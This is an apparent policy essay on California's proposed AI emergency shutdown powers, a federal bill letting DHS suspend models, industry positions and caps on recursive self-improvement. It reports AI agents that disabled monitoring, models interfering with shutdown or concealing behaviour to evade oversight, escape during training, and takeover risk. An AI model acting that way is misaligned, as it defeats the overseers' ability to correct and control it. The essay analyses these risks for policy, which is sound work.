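For incidents that last hours, the developer's ability to stop a model matters more than the state's authority. The report would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, which SB 1047 would have required before training. A shutdown exercise before 20 September might have revealed that the automatic stop was missing. The state's power suits a longer emergency, such as a company that keeps running a dangerous agent because turning it off would cost too much.

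MINT Research (2026) describes a July bill in Congress with broader triggers. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could slow a system down, restrict its capabilities, suspend it or make the developer return to an earlier version. DHS could act if a model interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealed behaviour to evade monitoring, met a definition of loss of control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. Both figures are well below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Filing a challenge within 48 hours would not pause an order, and disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day.

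The range of milder measures is sensible, because an abrupt shutdown can hurt people. Hospitals, banks or software companies may depend on the model, and returning them to an earlier version would usually do less damage than cutting them off. The trigger for concealed behaviour is more difficult. OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring might have met it, so a company considering a similar disclosure would have to weigh the chance that DHS would suspend its model.

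Opponents of shutdown powers can reasonably worry about who will hold them. An ambitious governor could stop a model to look decisive, or threaten to stop one because its maker had criticised the state. Court review limits such abuse but comes after the order has taken effect, and a company might lose customers in the days before a judge reversed it. A legislature could require two offices to agree to an order and make it expire within days unless a court extended it. The state could then still act in an emergency, though with some delay.

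A shutdown order from California might also exceed the state's authority. It would stop a model that people use all over the world, perhaps on servers in another state, and the company could argue that only the federal government may do that. Andrew Freedman, one of the report's supporters, expects debates about state and federal powers, and disagreements over logistics, timing and costs. The argument for federal authority is strong in principle, since one agency could act for the whole country and wouldn't give companies conflicting orders, but it is a weaker reason for California to wait while Congress has passed no such law.

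### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, mainly because states would have enforced it. The Next Web reported that in 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had also opposed. California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies calling for third-party safety checks.

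In June 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic published a framework for governments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It cites a gain in capability as evidence. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

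Anthropic proposes giving the government legal authority to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would publish regular risk reports, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's evaluations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if their developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic also wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluation improve.

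In August 2024, Anthropic predicted that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and the framework came 22 months later, so the change in its position is smaller than it looks. A company can oppose a rule while nobody knows how to test for a danger, and support it once the danger is clearer and the tests are better, without contradicting itself. The power to block release still leaves a gap, because it would not stop an agent from escaping during training. The security programme that the framework requires would have to prevent that.

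The companies' interests don't determine whether their proposals are good, but they are a reason to read the details. A developer that already pays for outside evaluation loses little if the law makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. That position is partly against its interest, since a company mainly interested in convenience would prefer a single weak standard.

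Some people inside the industry want to control the pace of AI as well as its safety. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and several industry leaders endorsed his call. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

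### From the report to a bill

On 23 November, a week after Bonta sued OpenAI, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Newsom expected the next administration to finish the work, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

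By 1 December the plan had changed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom would issue an executive order the following week to let state agencies start administrative work before the laws passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

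A special session would let the laws take effect immediately. Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call a special session, because a new Legislature was due to take its seats on 7 December. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and has promised independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority. A governor can prepare offices and draft forms by executive order, but only the Legislature can make a company open its models to a verifier or obey a shutdown order.

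### Whether these proposals abandon the iterative view

Near-miss reports, outside verification and tested shutdown procedures all help people learn from failures they survive, so anyone who believes in iteration has good reason to want them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 itself was meant as a step towards better-informed rules, and Newsom told Politico in September that California needs "to continue to iterate".

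The report's proposal on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, is harder to classify. The state would gain authority to cap the development and use of such systems once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. Until then, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

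A limit of this kind is a capability cap, but it can follow from the iterative view. If an AI system could design a better successor every few weeks and a careful investigation took months, the findings would come several models too late. Slowing the development of successors would give people time to use what they learn.

Researchers who value experiments can still think that the time for safe ones is running out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected to learn a great deal from trial and error. But Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that developers should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50%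 if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

*Newsom*, from the campaign group AI Special Session, calls for the cap immediately, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. This is close to the view that safety must work on the first try, and evidence from 2026 gives it some support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, warns in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that it is an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, adds that incident reporting and independent scrutiny helped aviation and medicine but may not be enough for AI.

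An immediate cap could also hold back safety work, since a hasty definition of automated research could stop an AI agent from testing another agent's defences. A standby power avoids that problem if officials can tell when to use it, but "material risk of catastrophe" is a vague trigger that two competent experts could apply differently to the same evidence. The legislature could make it more precise by naming results that would start a formal review, such as a model completing most of the work on its successor without human help. Officials would learn of such a result from the computing disclosures and the verifiers' findings, so if the cap were enacted without those two measures, they would have to guess whether one had occurred.
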